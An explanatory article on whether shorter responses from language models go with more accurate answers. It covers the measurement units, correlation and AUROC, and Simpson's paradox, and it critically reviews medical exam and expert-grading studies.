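# Response length and correctness: whether shorter explanations indicate more accurate answers from language models

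## What the question asks and the terms needed to answer it

A language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to a written prompt. Given a question, it usually returns an answer and some sentences supporting it. The amount of text varies widely between questions and between models. The question is whether response length (the amount of text a model produces for one question) is statistically related to correctness (whether the answer is right).

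Suppose a shopkeeper asks a chatbot how much sales tax she owes on a quarter's sales, and it gives her a figure with two sentences of explanation. She has no answer key to check it against. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) describes this as the ordinary position of users, in that models offer no guarantee of correctness and people must use the accompanying text to help decide whether to trust an answer. The shopkeeper's explanation may be short because the matter is simple, or because the model had no sound basis for the figure. Published findings on length conflict, as *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (Feng, Kempe and colleagues, 2025) observes. To weigh them, one has to know which text the researchers counted, which answers they compared and what kind of claim they were making.

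### Which text, in which unit

A language model can produce a final answer, an explanation and a reasoning trace for a single question. *Thinking*, a documentation page from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses the example of finding the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The final answer is 21, which is two characters long. The explanation is the visible text that justifies the answer to the reader. In this example, it is a few lines showing Euclid's method, which divides the larger number by the smaller, then the smaller by the remainder, and so on until the remainder is zero. The reasoning trace is the working that some models write before they answer, and it can include checks, restarts and abandoned attempts that are left out of the explanation.

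A reasoning model is a model trained to write such a trace, often a long one. Users rarely see it in full. Anthropic never returns the raw trace to its customers. It offers a summary written by a different model, and most of its recent models return that summary only on request. The summary is therefore a fourth text, shorter than the trace and partly the work of another system, and measuring its length does not measure the length of the trace.

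Length is usually measured in tokens, the units in which a model reads and writes text. According to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, a token can be a single character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark. As a rule of thumb, a token in English averages about four characters, or three-quarters of a word. Each model has a tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, and two tokenizers can cut the same sentence differently. Willison (2026), in *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, quotes Anthropic's estimate that the tokenizer it introduced with Claude Opus 4.7 turns the same text into between 1.0 and 1.35 times as many tokens as before. Because token counts depend on the tokenizer, Feng and colleagues count characters when they compare models.

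Token counts can also mislead when a model produces a hidden reasoning trace. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for software developers, gives a sample usage record in which 1,024 of a request's 1,186 output tokens belong to the trace. That leaves 162 tokens, perhaps 120 words, for the reader, so treating "output tokens" as the length of the explanation would overstate it by a factor of about seven. The guide puts the usual size of a trace anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, so this factor varies from question to question.

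Studies of "length" often measure different things. Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025), in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, measure the length of the reasoning trace. Su, Healey and colleagues (2025), in *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, count every token a reasoning model outputs and call the total its reasoning length. *Medical Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) counts the characters in the reasoning of one model, DeepSeek R1, while *TASE* (2025) averages the number of characters in the output of models running without a reasoning mode. A result about thousands of tokens of reasoning may not hold for a two-sentence explanation, so that needs to be tested separately.

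### Measuring whether length goes with correctness

Accuracy is the share of questions that a model answers correctly. Correctness describes a single answer, and statisticians usually write it as 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The questions typically come from a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with an answer key. According to the trade outlet Executive Gov, the US standards agency NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on that fixed set, from generalized accuracy, which estimates performance on the wider population of similar questions. A model that scores 80% on 100 chemistry questions might do somewhat better or worse on the next 100. Similarly, a link between length and correctness that researchers find on one benchmark might be stronger or weaker on other questions.

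Researchers most often express such a link as a correlation coefficient, a number that runs from −1 (one quantity falls as the other rises) through 0 (no such tendency) to 1 (both rise together). The two common kinds are Pearson's, which measures how closely the points on a graph follow a straight line, and Spearman's, which replaces each value with its rank (shortest, second shortest and so on) and measures only how closely the two orderings agree. If three models average 100, 200 and 300 words per response and score 60%, 70% and 80%, both coefficients are 1. If the middle model scores 62% instead, Spearman's stays at 1 because the order is unchanged, but Pearson's drops to 0.91 because the points no longer lie on a straight line.

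AUROC deals with a slightly different problem, that of telling right answers from wrong ones. Pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random. The AUROC of shortness is the chance that the right one is the shorter of the two, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that every right answer is shorter than every wrong one. (The letters stand for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", after a graph that one can do without here.)

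Suppose a model answers six questions. Its four right answers have explanations of 40, 60, 80 and 150 words, and its two wrong answers have explanations of 100 and 200 words. That gives eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right one is shorter in seven of them, the exception being 150 against 100, so the AUROC is 7/8, or 0.875. Now let the 150-word explanation run to 1,500 words and leave everything else alone:

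| Longest right explanation | Pearson (length and correctness) | Spearman (length and correctness) | AUROC of shortness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 words | −0.58 | −0.62 | 0.875 |
| 1,500 words | +0.24 | −0.41 | 0.75 |

One rambling but correct answer is enough to make Pearson's coefficient positive, wrongly suggesting that longer answers are better, while the two rank-based measures weaken but stay negative. Response lengths often include a few extreme values, so it matters which coefficient a study reports. Six answers are far too few to draw any conclusions from.

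Devic and colleagues prefer AUROC for judging signals such as length. It depends only on how the signal ranks answers, so it can be used with a length in words or tokens, which is not a probability and has no natural conversion into one. It also measures how well a signal separates right answers from wrong ones, which some other measures fail to do. For example, a model that attaches "70% confident" to every answer and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, because its stated confidence matches its success rate. But that confidence is the same for every answer, so it can't help identify the wrong ones, and its AUROC is 0.5.

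Researchers have to decide the direction of the signal beforehand, meaning whether shorter or longer responses count as more likely to be correct. Ranking by length instead of shortness would turn the 0.875 above into 0.125, even though the data and the relation would be the same. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, declares the direction of every signal once, in a specification table, and runs software tests on it, because a mistake there turns an AUROC of 0.72 into 0.28.

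### Models, questions and repeated answers

A between-model comparison compares models' average response lengths with their accuracy. Suppose model A averages 100 words and gets 60% of a test right, while model B averages 300 words and gets 85% right. The wordier model is more accurate here, but the two may also differ in size, training and the style their makers gave them, and any of these could affect both length and accuracy.

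A between-question comparison compares the lengths of one model's right and wrong answers across different questions. For example, the model might name the capital of Peru correctly in 15 words and get a point of inheritance law wrong in 400. Hard questions may need longer answers and also produce more errors, so difficulty is an obvious confound, a third factor that affects both length and correctness.

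For a within-question comparison, a researcher puts the same question to the same model many times. Models normally choose each token partly at random, so repeated attempts yield different texts and sometimes different answers. If ten attempts at the divisor problem give 21 eight times and 7 twice, the researcher can compare the lengths of the eight responses with those of the two. Because the question is the same, its difficulty cannot explain any difference in length. Su and colleagues call this the sample level and the comparison across questions the question level. A question that the model always gets right or always gets wrong allows no such comparison, and *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) discards these questions.

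A result at one level does not imply the same result at another. Model A's right answers could average 80 words and its wrong ones 130, while model B's right answers average 250 and its wrong ones about 580. These figures fit the overall averages above. Within each model the wrong answers are longer, and still the model that writes more is the more accurate. The two lower levels can part company as well, as in this invented case of one model answering two questions ten times each:

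| | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Easy question | 9, averaging 50 words | 1, of 40 words |
| Hard question | 2, averaging 350 words | 8, averaging 290 words |
| Both questions together | 11, averaging 105 words | 9, averaging 262 words |

Within each question, the right answers are longer than the wrong ones. Across all the questions together, the wrong answers are two and a half times as long as the right ones, because most of them belong to the hard question, where all the answers are long. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026), which concerns a different property of language models, uses the name for a trend across groups that disappears or reverses within each group. It points out that this is not a contradiction, because a cause that acts on whole groups should produce an association between the groups but need not produce one within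 them.

Which level matters depends on what the reader is deciding. If the shopkeeper is choosing between two chatbots, she needs the between-model comparison. If she is wondering whether to be more suspicious of today's reply than of last week's reply to another question, she needs the between-question comparison. If she asks about her tax twice and gets two figures, one with a short explanation and one with a long one, only a within-question comparison can help her choose between them.

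### Association, cause and warning

"Shorter answers are more accurate" can mean at least three things. The simplest is that short answers are right more often. This describes responses as the model produces them, and checking it requires measuring each response's length, grading its correctness, and comparing the two at a stated level of analysis.

A stronger claim is that shortening an answer makes it more likely to be correct. This is a causal claim, and an association between brevity and correctness does not support it. Students who leave an exam early may have higher marks because they know the material, but collecting everybody's papers after half an hour would not raise the class average. "Shortening" can also mean two things. Deleting sentences from a finished explanation leaves the final answer unchanged. A brevity instruction, a prompt that tells the model to answer briefly or within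 a word limit, leads the model to produce a new response, which may correct the old answer or introduce an error. To learn which, researchers have to change the length and hold as much else as possible fixed. *U-Space* (2026) puts the two kinds of evidence under separate headings, "observed association" and "controlled intervention", and classes even a comparison among traces of similar length as observational, because nobody has altered a trace.

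The remaining claim is that length can flag a doubtful answer, which can be true even if length doesn't cause errors. If question difficulty is a confound that produces both long explanations and errors, then a long explanation suggests a harder question and a higher chance of error, even though shortening it wouldn't make the answer more accurate. Length can still serve as a warning in this case, provided that the answers being judged resemble those on which researchers measured the relation.

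Long explanations are a useful warning only if length is fairly strongly associated with errors. A real difference in average length between right and wrong answers may be too small to help with any one answer. In a hypothetical set of 100 answers, 20 are wrong and 30 have long explanations, meaning more than 300 words. Of those 30 answers, 14 are wrong. Using this long/short division to tell right answers from wrong ones gives an AUROC of 0.75. A reader who rechecks all 30 answers with long explanations will catch 14 of the 20 errors, which is worth the effort, but she will also recheck 16 correct answers and miss the six errors that have short explanations.

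## Counting words and sentences in right and wrong exam answers

The simplest way to study length and correctness is to give one model an exam and compare the lengths of its right and wrong responses. Multiple-choice exams suit this well because they are marked against an answer key, so how persuasive an explanation sounds doesn't affect the mark. Several published examples come from medicine and dentistry, where researchers mainly wanted to know how well chatbots answer professional questions and counted words as a secondary measure.

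### Running the comparison

The prompt and the model's settings have to stay the same throughout, and each question should go into a new conversation so that nothing carries over. Taloni, Borselli and colleagues (2023) worked this way in *Comparative performance of humans versus GPT-4.0 and GPT-3.5*, putting 1,023 questions from an American course for eye doctors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. When a reply discussed the topic without choosing an option, they asked the question again with the words "You must choose one" added (28 questions for GPT-4 and 37 for GPT-3.5). An earlier ophthalmology study they discuss had marked such replies as wrong. Under that rule, GPT-4's 180 wrong answers could have become as many as 208, so researchers should decide how to score these replies before they look at any lengths.

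They should then save every response in full, with its formatting, the model's name and version, and the date. It also helps to record whether the response ended naturally or hit a token limit. The limit determines the length of a truncated response, which may contain no answer to mark.

Length also depends on which text is counted. Karaca, Başer and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of Large Language Model Interfaces in Third Molar Surgery*, keep only the final visible response and leave out any hidden reasoning, which is the right choice for a question about explanations. Even the visible text can contain a lot that is unrelated to the chosen option. *Performance of large language models on the radiation and cancer biology practice* (2026), which tested older models on 335 exam questions, found that they often explained why each rejected option was wrong, although the prompt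 had not asked for this. GPT-3.5 did so on 37% of the questions and GPT-4 on 57%. Discussing every option makes a reply longer than defending a single choice, whether or not that choice is right.

A short script can then count the words, sentences and tokens, using the model's own tokenizer for the tokens. The script marks an answer right only if the letter the model submitted matches the key. That letter can differ from the one the model reached in its working. *Medical Reasoning in LLMs* describes a case in which the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 reached the correct option, A, in its reasoning trace but submitted B. The script marks this answer wrong and records the length of its trace in the group of wrong answers.

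The researcher now has two lists of lengths. For each list, the researcher needs the number of answers, the mean length and the standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely the lengths spread around the mean.

### What counts as a sentence

Sentences are much harder to count than words, because chatbots write in headings, lists and tables as well as prose. Suppose an exam question asks for the average speed of a car that covers 150 km in 2.5 hours. The reply has the heading "Solution" and the sentence "Average speed is distance divided by time." Three list items without full stops follow: "Distance: 150 km", "Time: 2.5 hours" and "Speed: 150 / 2.5 = 60 km/h". The last line is "The answer is B."

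| Counting rule | Sentences |
|---|---|
| Every full stop ends a sentence, including decimal points | 4 |
| A full stop ends a sentence only before a space or at the end of the text | 2 |
| As in the row above, after adding a full stop to every heading and list item | 6 |
| Each list item is a sentence, but headings and list items of under four words do not count | 3 |

The word count varies far less. Splitting the reply at spaces gives 25 words, 23 without the standalone division and equals signs, or 21 if the model writes the formula without spaces.

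Published studies use several of these rules. *Comparative Evaluation of Large Language Models in Responding to Common Misconceptions* (Gül, Çolak and colleagues, 2026) strips out the formatting symbols and adds a full stop to any heading or list item that lacks one, which gives six sentences here. Karaca and colleagues count every non-empty paragraph or list item as at least one sentence, which gives a similar result. The rule that gives three sentences comes from an editing program for health leaflets, described in *Multiple Automated Health Literacy Assessments of Written Health Information* (2023).

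Tables and repeated questions also complicate counting. A table with four rows and three columns might count as one sentence, four or twelve, depending on how its cells are separated when it is copied as plain text. A model that opens by repeating a 70-word question adds 70 words that explain nothing. Karaca and colleagues delete the question and any web addresses from the response before counting, but *Benchmarking public large language model responses to patient-facing varicose veins questions* (2026) leaves web addresses and bullets in.

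Mac, Ayre and colleagues (2022) show how much difference such preparation can make in *Comparison of Readability Scores for Written Health Information Across Formulas*. They ran ten health web pages through eight readability calculators, which estimate the school grade a reader needs, partly from average sentence length. One unedited page about diabetes scored grade 7.0 on one calculator and 19.9 on another, although both used the same formula. After the team removed incomplete sentences and mid-sentence full stops, all the calculators using that formula scored the page between 10.0 and 11.0. But for half of the pages, this cleaning discarded more than a fifth of the text.

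Applying the same counting rule to every answer can still bias a comparison of right and wrong answers. If a model tends to use lists on topics where it makes the most errors, the formatting alone will raise the sentence count of its wrong answers. Running the analysis on both the raw and the cleaned text would reveal this. *Freely accessible large language models for parent education in pediatric immune thrombocytopenia* (2026), which removes bullets, emojis and table borders but keeps headings, acknowledges that it did not run this check. For English prose, word counts are safer than sentence counts. For text full of formulas, or in languages that do not put spaces between words, counting characters avoids having to decide where a word ends.

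### A thousand ophthalmology questions

The June 2023 study by Taloni and colleagues tested models that are now long out of date, but it remains a clear example of the method. Both models wrote more when they were wrong. The first two rows of the table below come from the paper, and the rest are derived from them.

| | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 843, averaging 156 words (SD 54) | 674, averaging 202 words (SD 73) |
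| Wrong answers | 180, averaging 176 words (SD 61) | 349, averaging 213 words (SD 78) |
| Gap between the means | 20 words | 11 words |
| Cohen's *d* | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| Estimated AUROC of shortness | 0.60 | 0.54 |

Both gaps are statistically significant (P < 0.0001 for GPT-4 and P = 0.02 for GPT-3.5), meaning that gaps this large would rarely occur by chance if right and wrong answers had the same average length. But significance depends on the number of answers as well as the size of the gap. GPT-4's gap of 20 words is about four times its standard error of about 5 words. With four times as many questions, the standard error would halve, and a gap of five or six words would also be significant, though too small to be useful.

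Cohen's *d* removes the influence of sample size. *Not normal* (Perugini, Calignano and Pastore, 2026) defines it as the gap between two means divided by the pooled standard deviation, an average of the two groups' spreads weighted towards the larger group. For GPT-4, the gap is 20 words and the pooled standard deviation is about 55, so *d* is 0.36. For GPT-3.5, the gap is 11 words and the pooled standard deviation is about 75, so *d* is 0.15. By a common convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, although *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* (2013) warns that these labels are arbitrary.

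An AUROC is easier to interpret, and one can estimate it from the same figures. For a random pair of a right and a wrong answer, subtract the length of the right one from that of the wrong one. If both sets of lengths follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), so does this difference. Its mean is the gap between the two means, and its variance, the square of its standard deviation, is the sum of the two groups' variances. The right answer is the shorter one whenever the difference is above zero. Austin and Steyerberg (2012), in *Interpreting the concordance statistic of a logistic regression model*, give the resulting formula:

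AUROC = Φ( (mean of wrong − mean of right) / √(SD of wrong² + SD of right²) )

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. If the two groups have equal spreads, the formula reduces to Φ(*d*/√2). For GPT-4 the fraction is 20/√(61² + 54²), or 0.245, and Φ(0.245) is 0.60. For GPT-3.5 it is 11/√(78² + 73²), or 0.103, which gives 0.54.

A reader who saw one right and one wrong answer from GPT-4 and always picked the shorter would be right about 60% of the time. Length is even less useful for judging a single answer. On the same assumption of normal distributions, about 238 of GPT-4's 1,023 responses would be longer than 200 words, and about 62 of those would be wrong. That is an error rate of 26%, compared with 18% overall, but about two-thirds of all the errors would be in responses of 200 words or fewer. A word limit also wouldn't carry over from one model to the other,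 because GPT-4's wrong answers were shorter on average (176 words) than GPT-3.5's right ones (202).

These AUROCs are approximate because word counts rarely follow a bell curve. Counts cannot fall below zero, and a few very long responses usually stretch the upper end. Austin and Steyerberg tested their formula on simulated data from several distributions and found it least accurate for the log-normal, which also has a long upper tail. Perugini and colleagues found that the conversion from *d* can be badly biased when data are skewed or the two groups have different spreads. Anyone with the individual word counts can avoid the problem by counting the pairs directly, as in the earlier example of six answers.

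Both models also gave longer answers to longer questions. The relation was weak (coefficients of 0.212 for GPT-4 and 0.153 for GPT-3.5), but it means that part of an answer's length came from the question. Longer case histories may also be harder to answer, so question difficulty could account for some of the difference in length between right and wrong answers. Taloni and colleagues add that very wordy replies were often evasive and generic, which they take as a hint of uncertainty, but they report this as an impression and give no count of such replies.

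### Seven errors and a threshold of 5,000 characters

*Medical Reasoning in LLMs* reports a much larger gap for DeepSeek R1. The model answered 100 questions drawn at random from MedQA, a benchmark in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and got 93 right. Its reasoning traces averaged 3,648 characters (SD 2,132) for correct answers and 8,118 characters (SD 4,277) for the seven wrong ones. The difference is statistically significant (P = 0.032), and the paper gives a Cohen's *d* of 1.93, more than five times the figure for GPT-4 in ophthalmology. The researchers conclude that responses under about 5,000 characters are strongly associated with accuracy and propose this length as a practical threshold for judging confidence.

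The "explanation" they measured is the model's reasoning trace. Their prompt told the model to answer with just a letter, so there was hardly any explanation in the answer to count. A threshold of five thousand characters, roughly 1,250 tokens of reasoning, is meaningless for the two or three paragraphs that a user normally reads.

The more serious weakness is that there are only seven wrong answers. The true gap could plausibly lie anywhere between about 500 and 8,400 characters (a 95% confidence interval calculated from the published figures). The AUROC is just as uncertain. The paper's *d* implies 0.91 if right and wrong answers vary equally in length, but the wrong answers vary twice as much, and allowing for this gives 0.83. Even that figure is doubtful because it assumes lengths are normally distributed, and a normal distribution with the mean and spread of the right answers would give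 about 4% of them a negative length. Computing the AUROC directly from pairs of right and wrong answers would avoid this assumption, but each wrong answer would appear in a seventh of the pairs, so one unusual trace could still move the result by as much as 0.14.

Another problem is that the researchers proposed the threshold after seeing the lengths it was meant to separate. If seven of 100 traces were marked "wrong" at random, some cut-off would usually separate them from the rest better than chance. A threshold chosen afterwards fits those seven traces, including their accidental features, and will tend to do worse on new questions. Finding no errors in 70 short responses would also prove little, because the true error rate for short responses could still be about 4%, compared with 7% for the whole exam. A fair test would fix the threshold at 5,000 characters in advance and apply it to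 new questions. At a 7% error rate, about 1,000 questions would produce 70 errors.

The paper also suggests that software could automatically rerun long attempts with a prompt saying that the earlier reasoning was probably incorrect. If lengths are again assumed to follow bell curves, the published means and spreads imply that about 24 right answers and five wrong ones would be longer than 5,000 characters. On that rough estimate, the prompt would be mistaken about four times out of five.

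### Sentences and words in newer models

Gül and colleagues counted the sentences and words in responses from seven systems that were free to use in June 2026. They asked each system 30 questions on common misconceptions about gum disease, such as whether it can get better without treatment. Two gum specialists rated every response from 1 to 5 for accuracy and, separately, for comprehensiveness (how fully it covered the topic). The table's words-per-sentence figures are the mean word count divided by the mean sentence count.

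| System | Mean words | Mean sentences | Words per sentence | Correlation of words with comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monica AI | 186 | 18.7 | 10.0 | −0.02 |
| GPT-5.5 | 216 | 20.6 | 10.5 | 0.58 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 271 | 21.9 | 12.4 | 0.50 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 299 | 36.0 | 8.3 | −0.28 |
| Grok 4.3 | 355 | 28.5 | 12.4 | −0.15 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 381 | 26.1 | 14.6 | −0.33 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 431 | 39.3 | 11.0 | 0.50 |

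Which system gives longer answers can depend on whether length is measured in words or sentences. On average, Gemini wrote 81 more words than Copilot but about ten fewer sentences. Individual responses also varied widely in length, with DeepSeek V4's ranging from 71 to 810 words and from 5 to 89 sentences.

The last column shows how length correlates with comprehensiveness, and covering more ground normally takes more words. The correlation is statistically significant only for GPT-5.5, Claude and DeepSeek, and even for these systems it does not show that longer answers are more accurate. A broad response can still contain errors, and ratings of accuracy and comprehensiveness agreed only moderately across the responses, with a Spearman correlation of 0.44. Graders may also reward length for its own sake, a possibility that *Guideline-Concordant Answer Quality of Five Large Language Models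 on Indication Criteria* (2026) could not rule out for its own ratings.

The accuracy ratings leave almost no wrong answers to measure, so they can't support much of a comparison between the lengths of right and wrong answers. System averages ran from 4.46 to 4.88 out of 5, neither specialist rated any response below 3, and only 13 of 420 responses over two rounds of testing averaged 3.5 or lower. The few low scores are also uncertain. The specialists gave identical accuracy ratings 71% of the time, but their weighted kappa, which adjusts agreement for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.18. On re-examination, Gül and colleagues judged that some of the low-scoring responses agreed in substance with their reference answers. A better test would use questions that have definite correct answers and are hard enough to produce a fair number of errors.

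### What to report

A reader can redo the calculations in this section from the number of answers, the mean length and the standard deviation, given separately for right and wrong answers. These figures mean little unless researchers also state the unit, which text they counted, and how they treated lists, repeated questions and replies that chose no option. They should report the number of errors as prominently as the number of questions, since a test of 100 questions with seven errors provides only seven wrong answers to measure. They should also report an effect size with any P value, preferably an AUROC counted directly from pairs of right and wrong answers. For GPT-4 in ophthalmology, a sufficient statement would be: "Visible replies averaged 156 words (SD 54) for 843 right answers and 176 words (SD 61) for 180 wrong ones; *d* = 0.36, estimated AUROC 0.60."

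## Grading answers without letting their length decide

Most questions people ask chatbots outside exams have no answer key, so someone has to judge the whole reply, and its length is one of the first things a judge sees. Suppose the shopkeeper's tax question gets two replies. One gives the right figure in 30 words. The other covers rates, exemptions and filing dates in 300 words but gets the figure slightly wrong. A marker who checks each figure against the one from the shopkeeper's accountant will favour the short reply, while a marker who scores coverage may prefer the long one. Over a few hundred such pairs, length would correlate negatively with score if markers checked the figures and positively if they scored coverage, even though the replies were the same.

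Exact-match grading, which compares only the final letter, number or phrase with a key, is the method least affected by length. Length can still affect the mark through the software that looks for the final answer. If a token limit cuts a reply off before it reaches an answer, the software marks it wrong, which penalizes long replies. If the software searches the whole text for the right phrase, a long reply may earn credit for mentioning it in passing. Reading a sample of the replies next to their marks will usually reveal either problem.

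### What experts reward in a long answer

The link between length and accuracy scores can be very strong when experts grade the answers. *Guideline-Concordant Answer Quality of Five Large Language Models on Indication Criteria* tested five systems in the winter of 2024–25 on 26 questions from a German guideline on hip replacement. Three orthopaedic surgeons, who did not know which system wrote each answer, agreed on an accuracy score from 1 to 4 for each of the 130 answers. Each doubling of the word count multiplied the odds of a higher accuracy score by 16.2 (95% confidence interval 6.8 to 38.7).

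The researchers compared each answer's length with that of the other answers to the same question, so questions that call for longer answers cannot explain the result. Differences between the systems explain part of it, because GPT-4o wrote the most and also scored best. Holding the system constant reduced the multiplier to 10.3 (3.6 to 29.7), which is still large. At that multiplier, if a 40-word answer has a 20% chance of the top score (odds of 1 to 4), an 80-word answer from the same system has a chance of about 72%.

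Some of this effect probably reflects real differences in content. The answers were short, averaging from 32 words for Consensus Premium, a research search tool, to 78 for GPT-4o. The researchers found that the two systems with the shortest answers more often omitted or simplified core recommendations. The wording of the scale also favours detail, because an answer gets the top score only if it needs no clarification. A 30-word answer with nothing false in it can therefore still lose a point.

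The rest may be a halo effect, in which one conspicuous quality raises people's opinion of other qualities. The researchers warned that they could not rule this out for the surgeons' separate ratings of comprehensiveness, where each doubling of length multiplied the odds of a higher score by 33.5. The surgeons saw the same full text when they scored accuracy, so the same doubt applies to those scores. However, GPT-4 scored almost as well as GPT-4o for accuracy (3.62 against 3.69) with 20% fewer words, so length did not fully determine the scores. Researchers could test directly for a halo effect by adding true but irrelevant sentences to some of the answers and checking whether new raters gave those answers higher accuracy scores. None of the six clinical studies in this section did this.

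### Adjusting scores for length

In *Response Quality of AI-Generated Answers to Orthodontic Patient Concerns* (Ozcan and Allaf, 2026), three orthodontists scored 312 replies to invented patient messages, in English and Turkish, from 1 to 5 on six separate scales. Word count correlated at 0.84 with comprehensiveness, 0.56 with empathy and only 0.26 with accuracy. Language may explain part of the correlation with accuracy, because the English replies were both longer and about 0.4 points more accurate than the Turkish ones. In English, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote twice as much as Claude Opus 4.5, but both averaged 3.98 for accuracy.

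However, Gemini had the highest average across all six scales in English, at 4.04, compared with 3.86 for GPT-4o and 3.85 for Claude. Ozcan and Allaf then adjusted the scores for length by estimating what each model would have scored if all three had written equally long replies.

The published averages imply that, among replies from the same model, the score rises by about 0.092 points per 100 extra words. The English replies averaged 367 words overall, and Gemini's averaged 180 words more. The adjustment therefore takes 1.8 × 0.092, or 0.17 points, off Gemini's score. Claude's replies were 102 words shorter than the overall average, so its score goes up by 0.09.

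| | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean words per English reply | 265 | 288 | 547 |
| Difference from the overall mean | −102 | −79 | +180 |
| Score before adjustment | 3.85 | 3.86 | 4.04 |
| Correction for length | +0.09 | +0.07 | −0.17 |
| Score after adjustment | 3.94 | 3.93 | 3.87 |

Gemini's lead of 0.19 points over Claude became a deficit of 0.07. A further analysis, which allowed for some patients' messages attracting higher scores than others, put the deficit at 0.065 (P = 0.017). Gemini's leads over Claude in comprehensiveness, empathy and personalisation also disappeared, and it had not led in accuracy to begin with.

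These adjusted scores are less reliable than they look. They estimate how each model would score with a reply of 367 words, but neither Claude nor GPT-4o wrote an English reply that long. Their longest had 355 and 357 words, while three-quarters of Gemini's had at least 471. The adjustment therefore extends a straight line across a range of lengths where there is almost nothing to compare. It also assumes that extra words raise every model's score by the same amount, which was not true for comprehensiveness. If Gemini used its extra words to answer more of a patient's questions, the adjustment removes something the patient would have valued, so it can show that a lead is associated with length but not that the extra text was padding.

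Unfinished replies can also distort the relationship between length and score. Ozcan and Allaf excluded 48 of Gemini's 60 Turkish replies for breaking off partway. Most of these were very short, and raters would presumably have given them low scores, so keeping them would have made longer replies look even better.

### Clinical studies with weaker or opposite results

In four other clinical studies, the link between word count and expert scores was weaker, absent or negative. In *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?*, Kara and Işık (2026) had three neurosurgeons rate 90 chatbot answers for patients recovering from surgery to join bones in the lower back. In *Comparative analysis of the performance of the large language models*, Yan, Fan and colleagues (2025) had six urologists score four models on 59 questions. *Chatbots versus retina specialists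 in answering real-world retina questions* (Bulla, Scocco and colleagues, 2025) used questions from viewers of a Brazilian YouTube channel. Eye doctors wrote half of the 160 replies, and chatbots wrote the rest. In *Guideline adherence and expert-rated potential safety concerns in AI-generated dietary advice*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) had three reviewers check 144 replies about diet in cirrhosis, a severe scarring of the liver, against seven-item lists.

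| Study | What the experts scored | Spearman correlation with word count |
|---|---|---|
| Kara and Işık | Accuracy, from 1 to 4 | 0.02 |
| Kara and Işık | Completeness, from 1 to 4 | −0.22 |
| Yan and colleagues | Accuracy and detail, out of 30 | 0.18 (not significant) |
| Bulla and colleagues | "Quality", on a 10-point accuracy scale | 0.36 overall; 0.37 for doctors; 0.04 to 0.19 within each chatbot (not significant) |
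| Liu and colleagues | Checklist items met, out of 7 | −0.22 overall; −0.60 for Qwen; 0.05 for DeepSeek; −0.09 for Claude |

The lumbar fusion result of 0.02 is weak evidence that length makes no difference to accuracy. The neurosurgeons gave the top mark in 77% of their individual accuracy ratings, which left little variation for length to explain, as with the gum-disease answers that Gül and colleagues tested. The completeness ratings are more surprising. ChatGPT's answers averaged 294 words and Claude's 462, yet the neurosurgeons rated them about equally complete (3.80 and 3.81), whereas in orthodontics the equivalent scale had the strongest positive link with length. Kara and Işık also had raters score relevance, with lower marks for unnecessary information. This penalises length directly, and the relevance scores had a correlation of −0.24 with word count.

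The urology figure is hard to rely on. The top score was for "comprehensive" answers, so the scores mix correctness with coverage. A correlation of 0.18 would have been statistically significant across all 236 answers, but the reported P value of 0.12 fits a sample of only about 75. The paper also reports a median total of 5 for one group of answers, which is impossible because six raters each gave at least 1, making the lowest possible total 6.

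In the retina study, the positive correlation came mainly from the doctors. Their replies had a median length of 47 words, and some of the shortest hardly addressed the question. A viewer whose father had bleeding in his eyes and found laser treatment painful was told little more than to book a consultation and share the channel's videos. That reply received the lowest possible score, as did a long paragraph from Claude 3 that said stress could contribute to a detached retina by raising the pressure in the eye. A low score can therefore mean that a reply was false or that it didn't answer the question, and short replies are more likely to have the second problem. Bulla and colleagues acknowledge that their raters may also have associated length with quality. The chatbots' scores varied little, which made any link between length and score among their replies harder to detect.

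The cirrhosis study used the most explicit rules. A reply earned the point for protein only if it gave a suitable numerical target, and it lost the point if it contradicted itself. Once a reply had covered all seven items, more text could not raise its score but could still lower it. The reviewers agreed closely, with a single-reviewer reliability of 0.94, where 1 is perfect.

Even so, the correlation of −0.60 for Qwen does not show that length made its replies worse. Qwen lost nearly all its points on 12 cases of recovery from hepatic encephalopathy, a disturbance of brain function caused by liver disease. If it also wrote more about those cases, the type of case could account for the correlation. ChatGPT wrote the longest replies, averaging 754 words, and met every item in all 36 cases. Because its scores did not vary, Liu and colleagues could not calculate a correlation for it.

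### When the grader is a computer program

Expert ratings are slow and expensive, so researchers often let software do the marking. One common method measures how many words a reply shares with a reference answer. Suppose the question is who won the 1911 Nobel Prize in Chemistry and the reference answer is "Marie Curie". The reply "The prize went to Marie Curie in 1911" contains both words of the reference, so its recall is 1. But only two of its eight words match, so its precision is 0.25. The usual score, called F1, combines the two:

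F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.4

Several earlier studies counted a reply as correct if a score of this kind reached 0.5. The sentence fails that test even though it names the right person, while the incorrect reply "Pierre Curie" scores exactly 0.5 and passes. If a reply of *n* words contains all of an *r*-word reference, its F1 is 2*r*/(*n* + *r*), so with a two-word reference, any correct reply longer than six words fails.

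Grading on recall alone removes the penalty for length, but a model could then get full marks by listing every plausible laureate, as long as Marie Curie was among them.

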